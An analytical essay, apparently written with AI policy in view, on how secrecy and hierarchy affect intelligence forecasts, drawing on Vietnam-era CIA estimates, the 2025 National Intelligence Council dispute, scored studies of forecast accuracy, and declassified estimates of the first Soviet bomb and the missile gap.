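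In late 1964, the US military command in Vietnam reported that infiltration by communist forces had risen by 250 percent. Robert McNamara and Dean Rusk, the secretaries of defence and state, were very unhappy with the new figures because they feared critics would accuse the government of inventing them to justify military action. John McCone, the director of central intelligence, ordered a review that covered, among other things, the Pentagon's influence on estimates. By early 1965 the agencies put the enemy's strength at 50,000 to 100,000, which was 50 percent higher than the command's earlier estimate. McCone blamed the low figures on the command's habit of underestimating the enemy and on slow reporting of new units. Military organisations therefore do not always inflate threats, and a command that has to show progress has a reason to undercount the enemy.

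In December 1964, the CIA's Saigon station wrote a bleak assessment without consulting the rest of the American mission, and Washington asked for a joint view. The station and the military command prepared one in February 1965, but Ambassador Maxwell Taylor approved it only after cutting the discouraging forecasts from the outgoing cable. The station sent the original text to CIA headquarters, where analysts used it in later assessments. That spring, Taylor cut the worst news from another gloomy draft, and the station again sent the full version to headquarters.

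A month before the February cable, Taylor had reported to Washington that the situation was "seriously deteriorating", so he was not hiding how bad things were. But he cut the forecasts, which are easier for a senior official to dismiss than facts because nobody can yet prove them right. The station's own channel served as a second chain of command, and it worked because nobody in it needed the ambassador's approval.

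Yet the uncut forecasts changed little, because the administration already had plenty of bad news. In 1963 McCone had tried to change the tone of his analysts' assessments, but by late 1964 he approved them as written and used them in briefings. Officials accepted that South Vietnam was failing and concluded that they had to escalate. McCone himself came to support heavy bombing of the North, against the advice of several of his officers. One of them, Harold Ford, told him that the chances were "considerably better than even" that the United States would have to leave Vietnam well short of its objectives. McCone did not respond to the officers' objections. American troops left in 1973, and South Vietnam fell two years later.

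McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, told President Johnson that some of the CIA's analysis was "a shade blue". He thought the agency was partly protecting itself by making sure it was first with the gloomy news. Bundy may have been right about the motive, since analysts who expect blame for missing a disaster have a reason to predict one. But the gloomy forecasts were correct. Uneven blame thus does further damage, because readers who know about it discount warnings they should believe.

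The account comes from the CIA and makes the agency look good, but it also records the agency's failures. The first full North Vietnamese combat units began moving south in September 1964, and the CIA did not report them until December. Stephen Marrin, a former CIA analyst who also contributed to the collection by Immerman and colleagues, argues more generally that better intelligence does not necessarily lead to better outcomes, because the problem is often the policy or its connection to intelligence.

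### Leaders who choose to hear less

Tullock looked mainly at what subordinates do to information, but leaders also decide how much of it can reach them. In *Bureaucracies at War* (2024), the political scientist Tyler Jost asks why governments start wars they go on to lose. He argues that leaders get the best information from institutions that include many agencies and let them talk openly to each other. But those institutions also give officials the means to punish a leader, so many leaders choose arrangements that give them worse information and more political security.

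Jost's examples include China's clash with the Soviet Union and Pakistan's move across the line of control in Kashmir. Chinese diplomats quietly doubted that the Soviet threat was as severe as Mao believed, and Pakistani diplomats knew that other countries were unlikely to tolerate the attack. In both cases, the way the leadership had set up its institutions kept those doubts from reaching the leader effectively. Jost supports the argument with data on many countries and detailed studies of China, India, Pakistan and the United States, according to Columbia SIPA's *'Bureaucracies at War' a new book by CWP alum Tyler Jost*.

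Jost, however, finds that bureaucracy helps leaders avoid disasters and that competition between agencies produces better information, so a leader who cuts out the layers may end up knowing less. The effect of the institutions is hard to isolate, because leaders who fear their own officials may also be more reckless for other reasons. His cases also concern decisions to risk war, and a forecast about technology usually threatens a leader less directly. But his argument should still apply when a leader has staked his reputation on an AI policy, because his opponents could then use a frank estimate against him.

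### The dispute over the National Intelligence Council

American officials faced a similar trade-off in 2025, in a dispute about a Venezuelan gang. The dispute involved the National Intelligence Council, which would also run any joint estimate of a rival's AI.

In late January, Stephen Miller, the White House deputy chief of staff, asked for an assessment of the gang Tren de Aragua. A month later the National Intelligence Council reported that Venezuela's government did not control it. On 15 March President Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act to deport people accused of belonging to the gang, and his legal case depended largely on the claim that the government did control it. *What's Normal—and What's Not—About ODNI's Request to Revise the NIC's Intelligence Assessment*, by a former intelligence official at the Washington think tank CSIS, uses press reports to describe what happened next.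 On 24 March Joe Kent, acting chief of staff to Tulsi Gabbard, told the Council to "rethink" its judgment. On 3 April he reportedly wrote that the assessment needed rewriting so that nobody could use it against Gabbard or the president. The second version, dated 7 April, added nuance but kept the conclusion. After its release in May, Gabbard dismissed Michael Collins, the Council's acting chair, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof.

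Critics say Collins lost his job for refusing to change the finding. NDTV's *Why An Email By US Intel Chief's Aide On Venezuelan Gang Raised* (2025) reports that two people familiar with the events told Reuters that Kent had pressed Collins to bring the finding closer to the administration's public claims and that Collins had refused. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said that without evidence to justify the dismissals, staff could only conclude their jobs depended on agreeing with the president.

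The administration says the two officials were the ones who politicised intelligence. Officials told Fox News that whistleblowers had accused Collins of political bias and of deliberately undermining the incoming administration. Gabbard moved the Council from the CIA to her own headquarters, saying this would let her hold people accountable for politicisation. Colorado Politics' *Gabbard purges 'Biden holdovers' on National Intelligence Council* (2025) reported that her deputy chief of staff, Alexa Henning, also complained that someone had leaked a classified Council product. Gabbard's office called the Reuters timeline "false and fabricated".

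The request to rethink also has an innocent explanation. CSIS points out that by late March the government had new interviews with detained migrants. In a dissent, the FBI took such interviews as evidence that some Venezuelan officials were helping the gang. The other agencies discounted them because detainees had reasons to tell investigators what they wanted to hear. Policymakers often, and rightly, ask analysts to revisit old judgments. Such requests become improper when they come with pressure for a particular answer.

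The public evidence for pressure is stronger than the evidence for bias. A second source confirmed the March email to Reuters, and in April Kent reportedly cited political protection, not new evidence, as his reason. Gabbard's office gave the Associated Press no examples of the two officials' opposition to Trump, and the whistleblower complaints are not public. The leak is a weak explanation for their firing because officials told Fox News that they had already fired two other people over it. However, the case for pressure still rests heavily on unnamed sources, and new administrations often replace senior officials.

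The pressure, if that is what it was, did not change the estimate, but it may affect later ones, since analysts across the agencies now have a clearer idea of what their superiors want to hear. Julia Curlee, a former CIA analyst, argues in *What They Want to Hear* (2026) that people in the agencies are learning from firings and lost security clearances that only silence protects a job. Prendergast's model predicts the same thing, but only a comparison of estimates from before and after the firings would show how much has changed.

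The Council has also lost people who would matter for AI. Senior officers responsible for analysis of China were among those who had left by June 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New acting intel czar Bill Pulte starts trimming staff as Trump urged* (2026). Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, has long wanted a smaller Director's office and welcomed the return of career officers to their home agencies. The layer arithmetic gives his view some support, because removing one of six layers that each keep 90 percent raises the share that gets through from 53 to 59 percent. But the Council is also where agencies have to answer each other, and Jost's work suggests that leaders lose information without that.

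According to *Secret Chaos Inside Trump's Spy Agency Exposed* (Palmer, 2026), Jay Clayton, who became Director in August 2026, wants to return the office to traditional work such as coordinating the agencies. In October he also took charge of AI policy at the White House (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). Critics in both parties had already argued that the Director can pressure analysts because he controls the president's daily briefing (The Washington Times, 2026), and Clayton now also has his own AI policy to defend. Holding both jobs gives analysts a shorter route to the White House, but it weakens the old separation between the people who make policy and those who judge the facts behind it.

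## How accurate closed forecasts are when scored

Secrecy and rank both give closed establishments reasons to misjudge, but only scored forecasts, which are rare, can show how much they do. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, observed that US agencies did not systematically assess their estimates, so nobody could say whether their critics were generalising from a few famous failures. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, found that most intelligence organisations do not track their accuracy and therefore do not know what biases their analysts have. Some in the United States have argued against scoring because the results would expose analysts to too much criticism.

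The few existing studies conflict less than they seem to because they scored different kinds of forecasts. One scored quick guesses by officials, who were badly overconfident. Another scored finished intelligence by analysts, who were accurate but underconfident.

### What officials believe before anyone checks them

In the largest study, *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), Dartmouth political scientist Jeffrey Friedman surveyed 1,894 officials from more than forty countries between 2015 and 2023. They were studying at the US National War College, the NATO Defense College, or a military school in Canada or Norway. About three quarters were serving officers, and the rest came from foreign ministries, intelligence agencies and similar bodies. In most classes, almost everyone took the survey, so the results do not depend on a few volunteers.

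Each official gave probabilities for 30 to 40 statements, which produced 63,130 judgments. Most statements were about the present, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. About 2,500 judgments were forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022.

Statements that officials gave a 90 percent chance were true about 57 percent of the time, and those they gave a 10 percent chance were true 32 percent of the time. When officials claimed complete certainty, they were wrong in more than a quarter of cases. The average Brier score was 0.280, and 68 percent of the officials scored worse than 0.25, the score for answering "50 percent" to everything.

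The officials did know something, since the statements they rated as likelier were more often true. But overconfidence worsened their scores more than this knowledge improved them. Of the statements they put at 90 percent, 57 percent were true, which gives an average score of 0.57 × 0.1² + 0.43 × 0.9² = 0.354. If they had said 57 percent each time, they would have scored 0.245 with the same knowledge.

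Friedman also found that officials leaned towards "yes". He asked some how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others how likely the reverse was. The two average answers should sum to 100 percent, but across 280 such questions they summed to 110. This matters for threat inflation, which means judging a danger greater or more certain than the evidence warrants. An analyst whose boss asks "is the rival building this weapon?" may give a higher probability than one whose boss asks what the rival is doing with its money.

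The public did about as badly as the officials, which suggests that closed establishments mostly inherit this overconfidence rather than cause it. A group of 775 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, took the same survey as one War College class. Statements they rated 80 percent likely to be true were true 55 percent of the time, the same as for the officials overall. At 95 percent, the figures were 55 percent for the public and 62 percent for the officials. Volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting contest, did much better, with 85 percent of their 95 percent forecasts coming true, but they were answering different questions.

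How overconfident people look depends heavily on the questions. They tend to look overconfident on hard questions and much less so on easy ones, and a survey that favors questions with surprising answers will make almost anyone look overconfident. Friedman's finding held across many subjects and all nineteen classes, so a few trick questions are unlikely to explain it, but the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy could well be different with another set of questions.

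A bigger limit is that the officials were giving quick answers to a survey, with no secret reports, no colleagues to argue with and no superior to please. Their scores are therefore weak direct evidence of how any of those things affect a forecast. Friedman defends the method on the grounds that first impressions anchor later thinking, and that senior people often skip the later thinking. His example is the Bush administration, which invaded Iraq in 2003 on an intuition that American forces could easily stabilise the country.

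### What two minutes of training did

Before forecasting, some of the officials, chosen at random, spent about two minutes reading an explanation, with a chart, of how overconfident earlier classes had been. The 689 who read it averaged a Brier score of 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the 643 who did not. Almost all of the improvement came from lower confidence. Readers' answers were an average of 23 points from 50 percent, compared with 28 points for the others.

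That improvement took little effort, but it was modest. The trained group still scored worse than someone who answered "50 percent" to every question. Each official took only one survey, so Friedman could not tell how long the effect lasted. He cites other work in which longer training also helped. Kelly and Mandel found that a course of six videos made intelligence analysts more accurate, and the Good Judgment Project got better forecasts from volunteers randomly assigned to an hour of online training.

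Advice to be less certain helps only people who are too certain. It would have made the forecasts of the analysts in the next study worse.

### Finished forecasts from a closed unit

The best evidence in favor of closed analysts comes from Canada. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts that fifteen government analysts wrote about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. The analysts' unit included numerical probabilities for most of its forecasts in the internal version of each report, but not in the version that went to ministers and officials. One forecast gave a one in ten chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war in the next six months.

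The analysts were on the right side of 50 percent for 94 percent of the forecasts, and their Brier score was 0.074. A forecaster who always gave the overall frequency of such events as the probability would have done worse, scoring 0.240.

They were also too cautious. Mandel and Barnes looked for the correction that would best fit the record, using a formula that stretches probabilities away from the middle:

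corrected probability = fᵃ / (fᵃ + (1 − f)ᵃ)

Here f is the original probability and a is the amount of stretching. With a = 1, nothing changes. The best fit was a = 2.2, which turns 75 percent into 92 percent and 60 percent into 71 percent. After the correction, the typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies fell from about 13 percentage points to 4. This somewhat overstates the gain, because a was fitted to the same forecasts it was used to correct.

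The study's main weakness, and a serious one, is that the unit might have scored this well by answering easy questions. Most countries do not start a war in any given six months, and a newspaper reader could have predicted that. The analysts also chose which forecasts to write down, and no outsider forecast the same events. However, experts rated each forecast as easier or harder, and the analysts still did very well on the harder group, which is some evidence against this explanation.

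Omitted forecasts are less of a worry. Mandel and Barnes left out about 16 percent of the forecasts because their wording ("could", "might") was too vague to convert to a number, and about 20 percent of those with numerical probabilities because the outcome was unclear. Counting the vague forecasts as 50 percent guesses raised the Brier score only to 0.097, and counting the unclear outcomes as partial hits and misses gave 0.090.

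The unit's hierarchy may even have made its forecasts more accurate. A manager reviewed each forecast, and analysts often consulted colleagues and other officials first. Mandel and Barnes suggest that having to defend their judgments to sceptical people made the analysts careful. They were most cautious on the forecasts that mattered most for policy, which is consistent with fear of being blamed for a confident mistake. As a result, readers probably got less confident forecasts than the evidence justified on the subjects where confidence would have been most useful.

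This is in tension with Prendergast's model, in which subordinates shade their reports towards the boss's opinion, but both can be right. Analysts have a reason to be accurate when their manager has no stake in the answer, and a reason to agree when the manager has already announced one. Nobody recorded what the Canadian analysts thought before their managers saw the drafts, so the study can't show whether review improved or worsened their forecasts.

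Senior analysts were also better than their juniors at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not. Seven of the fifteen analysts counted as senior for at least part of the period, and senior analysts wrote about two thirds of the forecasts.

American estimators also seem to have learned. In *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, Miller (2021) checked close to 200 US assessments of foreign countries' nuclear intentions from 1957 to 1966, and close to 80 percent of those he could test were correct. Accuracy rose from very low in the early assessments to very high in the later ones, and Miller concludes that the agencies learned from their failures. So secrecy does not make learning impossible. The agencies repeatedly asked the same question about a fairly small set of countries, and within a few years they could see which ones were building a bomb.

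The 80 percent figure has no baseline for comparison. Only France and China tested a first nuclear weapon in those ten years, so a forecaster who was sceptical about every country would also have been right quite often, although Miller scored intentions, which are harder to judge than tests. It is also unclear whether outsiders would have improved at the same rate as the subject became more familiar.

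### Cleared analysts in reports and in a market

Comparing official and informal forecasts made by the same kind of people should show something about the official route. Stastny and Lehner (2018) came close to this comparison in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*. They drew 99 questions from 41 intelligence reports from 2012 to 2014, each the agreed view of several analysts from several agencies. They then compared the reports with the US agencies' own prediction market, where people trade on outcomes and the price gives a shared probability. The market had thousands of traders, who used points instead of money, and all had clearances because it ran on a classified network.

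The reports used phrases like "moderate confidence", so five experienced analysts with access read them and wrote down the probability that each report implied. On average, the market's probabilities were 0.302 away from what happened and the reports' were 0.416 away, a difference of about eleven percentage points per question.

The market had newer information, since its forecasts came weeks or months after the reports. Stastny and Lehner tested whether that explained the market's lead. If it did, the lead should have grown with the delay, but it shrank from 0.170 for questions posted within 35 days to 0.017 for those posted after more than 50. When the readers adjusted the forecasts for recent events, the reports' error fell only to 0.394.

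Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*, questioned the comparison between the market and the reports because the readers had given their own forecasts before reading each report. Those personal forecasts had a Brier score of 0.194, about the same as the market's 0.188, while the probabilities they drew from the reports scored 0.252. The readers' personal forecasts were strongly correlated with the probabilities they drew from the reports. Mandel concluded that the readers' own views had influenced how they interpreted the reports, and that the study had in effect compared the market with five analysts outside it.

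The leak of readers' own views is a weaker objection than it seems, because it probably made the reports look more accurate than they were. The readers' forecasts were better, and mixing a better forecast into a worse one should improve it. Some correlation between the readers' forecasts and the reports was also inevitable, because both covered the same events.

Mandel's other point, that it is hard to extract a number from a whole report, is a stronger objection. If readers misread at random, sometimes too high and sometimes too low, the average squared misreading adds directly to the reports' score. The gap between the reports and the market was 0.064, so misreadings of about 25 points would explain all of it, since 0.25² is roughly 0.063. Readers did disagree by 50 points or more on 22 of the 83 questions that at least two of them answered. They were closer on most of the others, so misreading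 probably explains only part of the gap. Even if vague wording caused all of it, the reports still served ministers worse than the market would have, because a minister also has to guess what a report means.

Neither the market nor the reports were well calibrated. Events given a probability of around 70 percent happened in 4 of 15 cases for the market and 8 of 24 for the reports. Both sets of forecasts were too high, which matches the lean towards "yes" in Friedman's surveys.

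In 37 cases, a reader moved her own forecast in the opposite direction from a report's forecast after reading it, and in 32 of them she became more accurate. One reader started at 60 percent, thought the report implied 75, and ended at 25. Stastny and Lehner take this to mean that the analysis in the reports was worth more than the forecasts attached to it. That would fit an account in which analysts start with good evidence but the conclusion is distorted as it moves up the hierarchy. However, the readers often worked months later and knew what had happened since, which could explain much of the result.

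Hierarchy may have made the reports less accurate, since they went through coordination between agencies and the market's forecasts did not. But Mandel lists many other differences. Traders picked their questions, changed their forecasts whenever they liked and learned how accurate they had been. They had also volunteered, so they were probably more comfortable with numbers. An analyst assigned to write a report has none of these advantages. Secrecy can't explain the difference in accuracy, because both groups had access to secrets.

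### Did amateurs beat analysts by 30 percent?

The often-repeated claim that amateurs without access to secrets beat intelligence analysts by 30 percent goes back to David Ignatius's November 2013 column in The Washington Post, *More Chatter Than Needed*. Ignatius cited an unnamed participant in a forecasting project, who said its best forecasters had done about 30 percent better than the average for analysts who could read intercepts. *Can policymakers trust forecasters*, from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, calls this an unsourced leak.

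The Good Judgment Project was one of several teams in a four-year contest run by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies. Thousands of volunteers forecast world events for the project. Each year it labelled the top 2 percent "superforecasters" and put them together in teams.

Seth Goldstein, who managed the programme at IARPA, and three colleagues later compared the project's scores with those of the agencies' own prediction market, which Stastny and Lehner also used, on 139 questions from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. The project's best method had an error score of 0.15, which was 34.7 percent lower than the market's 0.23. This does not mean that the outsiders were right a third more often.

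Ignatius's column cannot have been based on this comparison, because fewer than a fifth of the 139 questions had closed when the column appeared. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who point this out, work for Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project. They think Ignatius may have seen the previous year's results, but they do not know. AI Impacts, in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, quotes another version of the claim, in which the project as a whole beat the agencies' market by 25 or 30 percent.

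The winning method drew on both ordinary volunteers and superforecasters, as Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler confirm. Popular accounts also wrongly credit superforecasters alone, whom Goldstein's team never tested separately. The company has corrected its website.

The most important difference was in how the two sides combined their forecasts. The agencies used a market. The project's winning method took each person's latest probability, gave more weight to people with good records and relevant expertise, and then moved the result further from 50 percent, much as Mandel and Barnes did with the Canadian forecasts. Goldstein's team picked it afterwards as the best of many methods, although several others came within 2 percent of it. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review by the research consultancy Arb (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022), adds that in the same comparison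 the project's own market, open to people without clearances, did about as well as the agencies' market. A plain average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse than the agencies' market.

When both groups used a market, the 34.7 percent lead disappeared. This suggests that outsiders without access to secrets were about as accurate as analysts who had it, and that a better method of combining the outsiders' forecasts then put them ahead. Nobody knows how accurate the analysts' forecasts would have been if they had been combined the same way.

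It is also unclear how much of the gap came from the arithmetic and how much from giving the best people more weight. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016), which analysed the same kind of contest, found that elite crowds beat ordinary ones by a margin much larger than the difference between markets and polls. If that applies here, much of the advantage came from knowing which forecasters to listen to. An agency could learn this about its own staff, but it would first have to keep their scores.

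Even a tie is evidence against the belief that secret evidence makes forecasts much better, at least on questions about elections, wars and treaties over a few months. Secrets may still be useful, because the cleared traders may not have looked at any secret reports before trading. Christian Ruhl, who co-wrote a white paper on government forecasting, pointed out in a comment on the review that an analyst who specialised in the Horn of Africa might have been betting on the price of the rouble. He also argues that markets work badly on classified networks because too few people can join, so prices respond slowly. If he is right, secrecy hurt the agencies' forecasts by limiting the number of traders.

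### Forecasts of military technology

All of these questions concern political events or present facts. Forecasts about technology cover longer periods, and the evidence on them comes almost entirely from open sources. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) collected 81 predictions made in the 1990s, nearly all of them for 2020, from a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book, an Army study and a novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists judged whether each predicted system existed, giving partial credit if it partly did.

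The average score was 0.76, and it was higher by looser measures. *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (Kott and Perconti, 2025) summarises the result as "76% or better". Predictions about information technology (sensing, cyber and electronic warfare, command and control) averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. Kott and Perconti note that an earlier study of forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000 found a similar pattern, with about 80 percent right on computers and communications and fewer than half right on everything else. That study's suggested explanation was that computing was already getting steadily cheaper and better in 1967, so forecasters could extend a trend.

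The 0.76 depends heavily on the scoring rules. A prediction counted as true if, by 2020, any technologically developed country had a working system, had one on sale or was trying one out, even if nobody was using it widely. Fye and colleagues instead scored forecasts on whether the technology arrived close to the predicted date, and found a success rate of only 14 percent for forecasts of eleven years or more. A military service planning its budget usually wants to know when it can field a technology in quantity, which the first rule doesn't measure.

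Kott and Perconti also removed the hedges from predictions, so they scored "possible, if research succeeds" as "will be available". They did the scoring in 2018, two years before the forecasts came due.

More seriously, they counted only predictions that someone had made. They did not count technologies that no one on the list foresaw, though they say this failure is just as serious. A forecaster could score 1.00 and still miss the most important development. This omission matters for AI, where a surprise may do the damage.

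The scores are not evidence that closed establishments forecast technology well, because all five sources were public, including those written by people with military careers. The judges were Army scientists, and such forecasts help steer the Army's research programme. Still, the study gives a rough standard of accuracy, based on open forecasts of military technology, that closed forecasts would have to beat.

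### Whether any study isolates secrecy or rank

Mandel proposed a cleaner trial that would give the same questions to analysts working in the usual way and to the market, then change one feature at a time. To test the effect of secrecy, an agency could choose at random which cleared analysts receive classified evidence. To test the effect of rank, it could record each analyst's own probability before any superior saw it, and later score both that probability and the reviewed one. None of these studies ran either test, and the table shows how close each came.

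| Study | Comparison | Main result | Isolates secrecy? | Isolates rank? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman | Officials' quick judgments against the facts, with a rough comparison to the public | Statements put at 90 percent were true 57 percent of the time | No, the survey involved no secret evidence | No, everyone answered alone |
| Mandel and Barnes | One Canadian unit's forecasts against outcomes | Brier score of 0.074, with too much caution | No, outsiders did not answer the same questions | No, nobody scored the drafts |
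| Miller | US assessments of nuclear intentions, 1957–66, against events | Close to 80 percent of testable ones correct, and improving | No, there were no outsiders | No |
| Stastny and Lehner, with Mandel's critique | Agreed reports against a market of cleared analysts, 99 questions | Market 0.114 closer to the truth, but the method is in dispute | No, both sides had clearances | Partly, since the market skipped official review but differed in other ways too |
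| Goldstein and colleagues | Volunteers without clearances against the agencies' market, 139 questions | 34.7 percent less error for the volunteers' best method, and about a tie when both used markets | Partly, in the comparison of the two markets, though the people also differed | No |
| Kott and Perconti | Public predictions of military technology against what existed | Average of 0.76, higher for information technology | No, all the sources were open | No |

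## Declassified estimates of Soviet bombs, missiles and AI research

Old estimates sometimes make it easier to separate the effects of secrecy and rank than the scored studies do, because historians now know what evidence the forecasters had, what they concluded and who disagreed. The American estimates of Soviet weapons and AI research are among the best documented. People mostly study estimates that went badly wrong, so these cases can show how an error arose but not how often closed establishments make such errors.

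### The first Soviet atomic bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. The CIA had been forecasting the date for nearly three years, and *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, by the agency historian Steury (2005), traces how the forecasts changed.

| Date of forecast | Earliest possible date | Most likely date |
|---|---|---|
| 31 October 1946 | Not given | Between 1950 and 1953 |
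| 15 December 1947 | 1951 | Not given, but doubtful before 1953 |
| July 1948 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |

The first Soviet atomic test came almost four years before the date the analysts thought most likely and about ten months before the earliest they thought possible. Their July 1948 forecast went to President Truman. According to CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), the Atomic Energy Commission and the intelligence offices of the State Department, the Army and the Air Force agreed with it. There is no sign that anyone senior changed the date, or that a better forecast failed to reach senior officials.

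Soviet security was so tight that by March 1948 CIA officers abroad reported that no useful scientific information was leaving the country. The analysts therefore relied on their beliefs about Soviet uranium and on how long the American project had taken. In June 1947 they believed that the Soviets had at best a small test reactor, like the one the United States first ran in December 1942. The first American bomb test came two years and seven months after that reactor started. Adding the same interval to June 1947 gives January 1950, which the analysts called the absolute lower limit. They expected a uranium shortage to delay the Soviet bomb well beyond that.

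The interval that analysts took from American experience was about right, although Steury considers that experience a poor guide to the Soviet timetable. The Soviets started their first reactor in December 1946 and tested a bomb two years and eight months later. The analysts were wrong about the starting date and the uranium.

Analysts also had evidence that should have led them to revise their estimates. In December 1946 an engineer at a chemical works near Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant had begun making 500 kilograms of very pure calcium a day. The United States made three to five tons a year. Calcium that pure had no use outside a nuclear programme, and shipping papers showed it going to a Soviet uranium plant. That was enough calcium to make up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. At that rate the Soviets would have used up the 2,200 tons of uranium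 reserves that the CIA estimated they had in about three years. Either they were making far more calcium than they needed or the CIA's estimate was too low.

The analysts kept their figure, which came from prewar geological surveys. But the Soviets were mining deposits in the Urals that Western analysts did not know about. Henry Lowenhaupt, a CIA scientist at the time, blamed hubris. Steury suggests that the analysts, most of them scientists, were less comfortable with reports from spies than with hard data. Either way, analysts inside the closed establishment discounted excellent evidence that no outsider could have obtained.

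American secrecy also did some damage. According to a State Department note on the July 1949 estimate, part of the estimate fell under the law protecting atomic secrets, so the analysts could work with the British only on the uranium-mining figures. The note's writer also described new proof of a large Soviet programme to make heavy water, one of two materials suitable for running a plutonium reactor. If the Soviets relied on heavy water alone, they could not have a bomb before mid-1951. The writer had not heard even "low grade rumors" of suitable graphite, the other material, but did not rule it out. The plutonium for the first Soviet bomb came from a graphite reactor.

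The clearest failure to share information came after the test. On 3 September an American aircraft flying from Japan to Alaska picked up radioactive debris. In a collection of documents on the episode, Burr (2009) lists a letter of 20 September in which Vannevar Bush and other scientists advised the Air Force's chief of staff on the evidence. On the same day, although others in the government knew the test had happened, the CIA's estimating office issued a paper that repeated mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. Burr attributes this to the office's lack of contact with scientific intelligence.

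Burr also writes that spying on the American project saved the Soviets a year or two, which the CIA did not recognise until after 1949. Without spies, the test might have come in 1950 or 1951, still two to three years before the CIA's date.

Some people with less access to secrets made better forecasts. The historian Michael Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, finds that those with more secret information tended to expect a Soviet bomb later. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, gave estimates of up to 20 years in 1945. In a public article of 1946, the physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz estimated five years, or about 1951. Groves knew secretly that his side had bought up 97 percent of the world's known uranium. The shortage did slow the Soviets, but few people had looked for uranium before the war, and much more remained to be found.

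Gordin's pattern rests on a few people, and some do not fit it well. Bethe had been a senior scientist on the bomb project. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran its main laboratory, wrote in 1948 that the Soviets would not have a bomb "for a long time to come". Gordin also thinks the physicists were right partly by luck, because they did not foresee how much Stalin would force his population to sacrifice. And many forecasters never defined what "having the bomb" meant, which let people who had said "five years" in 1945 say it again in 1947 and 1949.

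After the test, the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told a congressional committee that the agency had been wrong by only a few months, counting from mid-1950, the earliest date it had considered possible. The committee's chairman replied by reading out the forecast of mid-1953. The CIA had given two dates and no probabilities, so each man could cite the date that supported his case. The agencies later improved, as Miller's figures on nuclear forecasts show, and in 1964 the United States announced China's first test a few weeks before it happened.

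### The missile gap

The next famous error was an overestimate of Soviet missiles. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in November a panel advising President Eisenhower warned of a coming "missile gap". Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at RAND, a research organisation that worked for the Air Force, remembered these fears peaking in the summer of 1958. According to *Are you really in a race?*, an essay that draws on his memoir, secret estimates projected that the Soviets would have several hundred ICBMs by 1960 or 1961 and thousands later in the decade.

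The agencies disagreed about how many ICBMs the Soviets would have on launchers. *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), a Top Secret memo, lists the number each had predicted the year before.

| Who made the forecast | Mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |
| CIA | 150 | 400 |
| Air Force | 200 | 700 |

In September 1961 the agencies estimated that the Soviets had between 10 and 25 launchers. By that estimate, the Air Force's forecast had been 8 to 20 times too high, and the Army and Navy's had been 2 to 5 times too high. Ellsberg put the true number at 4 missiles, when the United States had about 40.

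The spread between the services' estimates looks like self-interest. The Air Force, which would get most of the money for answering a Soviet missile force, gave the highest numbers, and the services competing with it for money gave the lowest. Analysts in each service had a chief who would welcome a particular answer. Self-interest cannot explain why the Army and Navy estimates were also too high. Nobody had good photographs of the places where the missiles might be, so all the services had to judge how hard the Soviets were trying. They assumed that a hostile government able to build a large force quickly would do so. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged this assumption by boasting that his factories turned out missiles "like sausages". Congress had also recently blamed the CIA for failing to predict the Soviet bomb, and analysts who are blamed more for missed threats than for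 false alarms will warn on weaker evidence.

In February 1960 a small group of officers from the services, the CIA and the National Security Agency, led by Army intelligence major James Clark, began studying where the Soviets had deployed ICBMs. By April they had concluded that the test range at Tyuratam was the only operational site. This was more accurate than the official estimate at the time, which was that the Soviets would have 35 missiles on launchers by that summer. Clark's group briefed the director of central intelligence, Allen Dulles, who did not suppress the finding. The agencies set up a permanent group to examine every suspected site.

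The estimate took another 17 months to fall to 10–25 launchers. In June 1961 the agencies still put it at 50 to 100. The delay had a reasonable cause as well as a bureaucratic one. Clark's group had found no other sites, but the United States had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, so more sites could have existed.

Satellite photographs settled the matter by making that argument much weaker. A Corona spy satellite first returned film in August 1960, and more successful missions followed in the summer of 1961. The first Soviet ICBM was so large that it had to travel by rail, so analysts could search along the railway lines. Once the photographs covered most of the likely places and showed few launchers, the lack of sites became evidence that there were few missiles. In September, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) attributed the "sharp downward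 revision" to new information. Oleg Penkovsky, an agent inside Soviet military intelligence, had also supplied material on the missile programme's troubles. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, it had little immediate effect because it clashed with expectations and his reliability was uncertain. The CIA's analysts had treated the engineer at Bitterfeld in much the same way.

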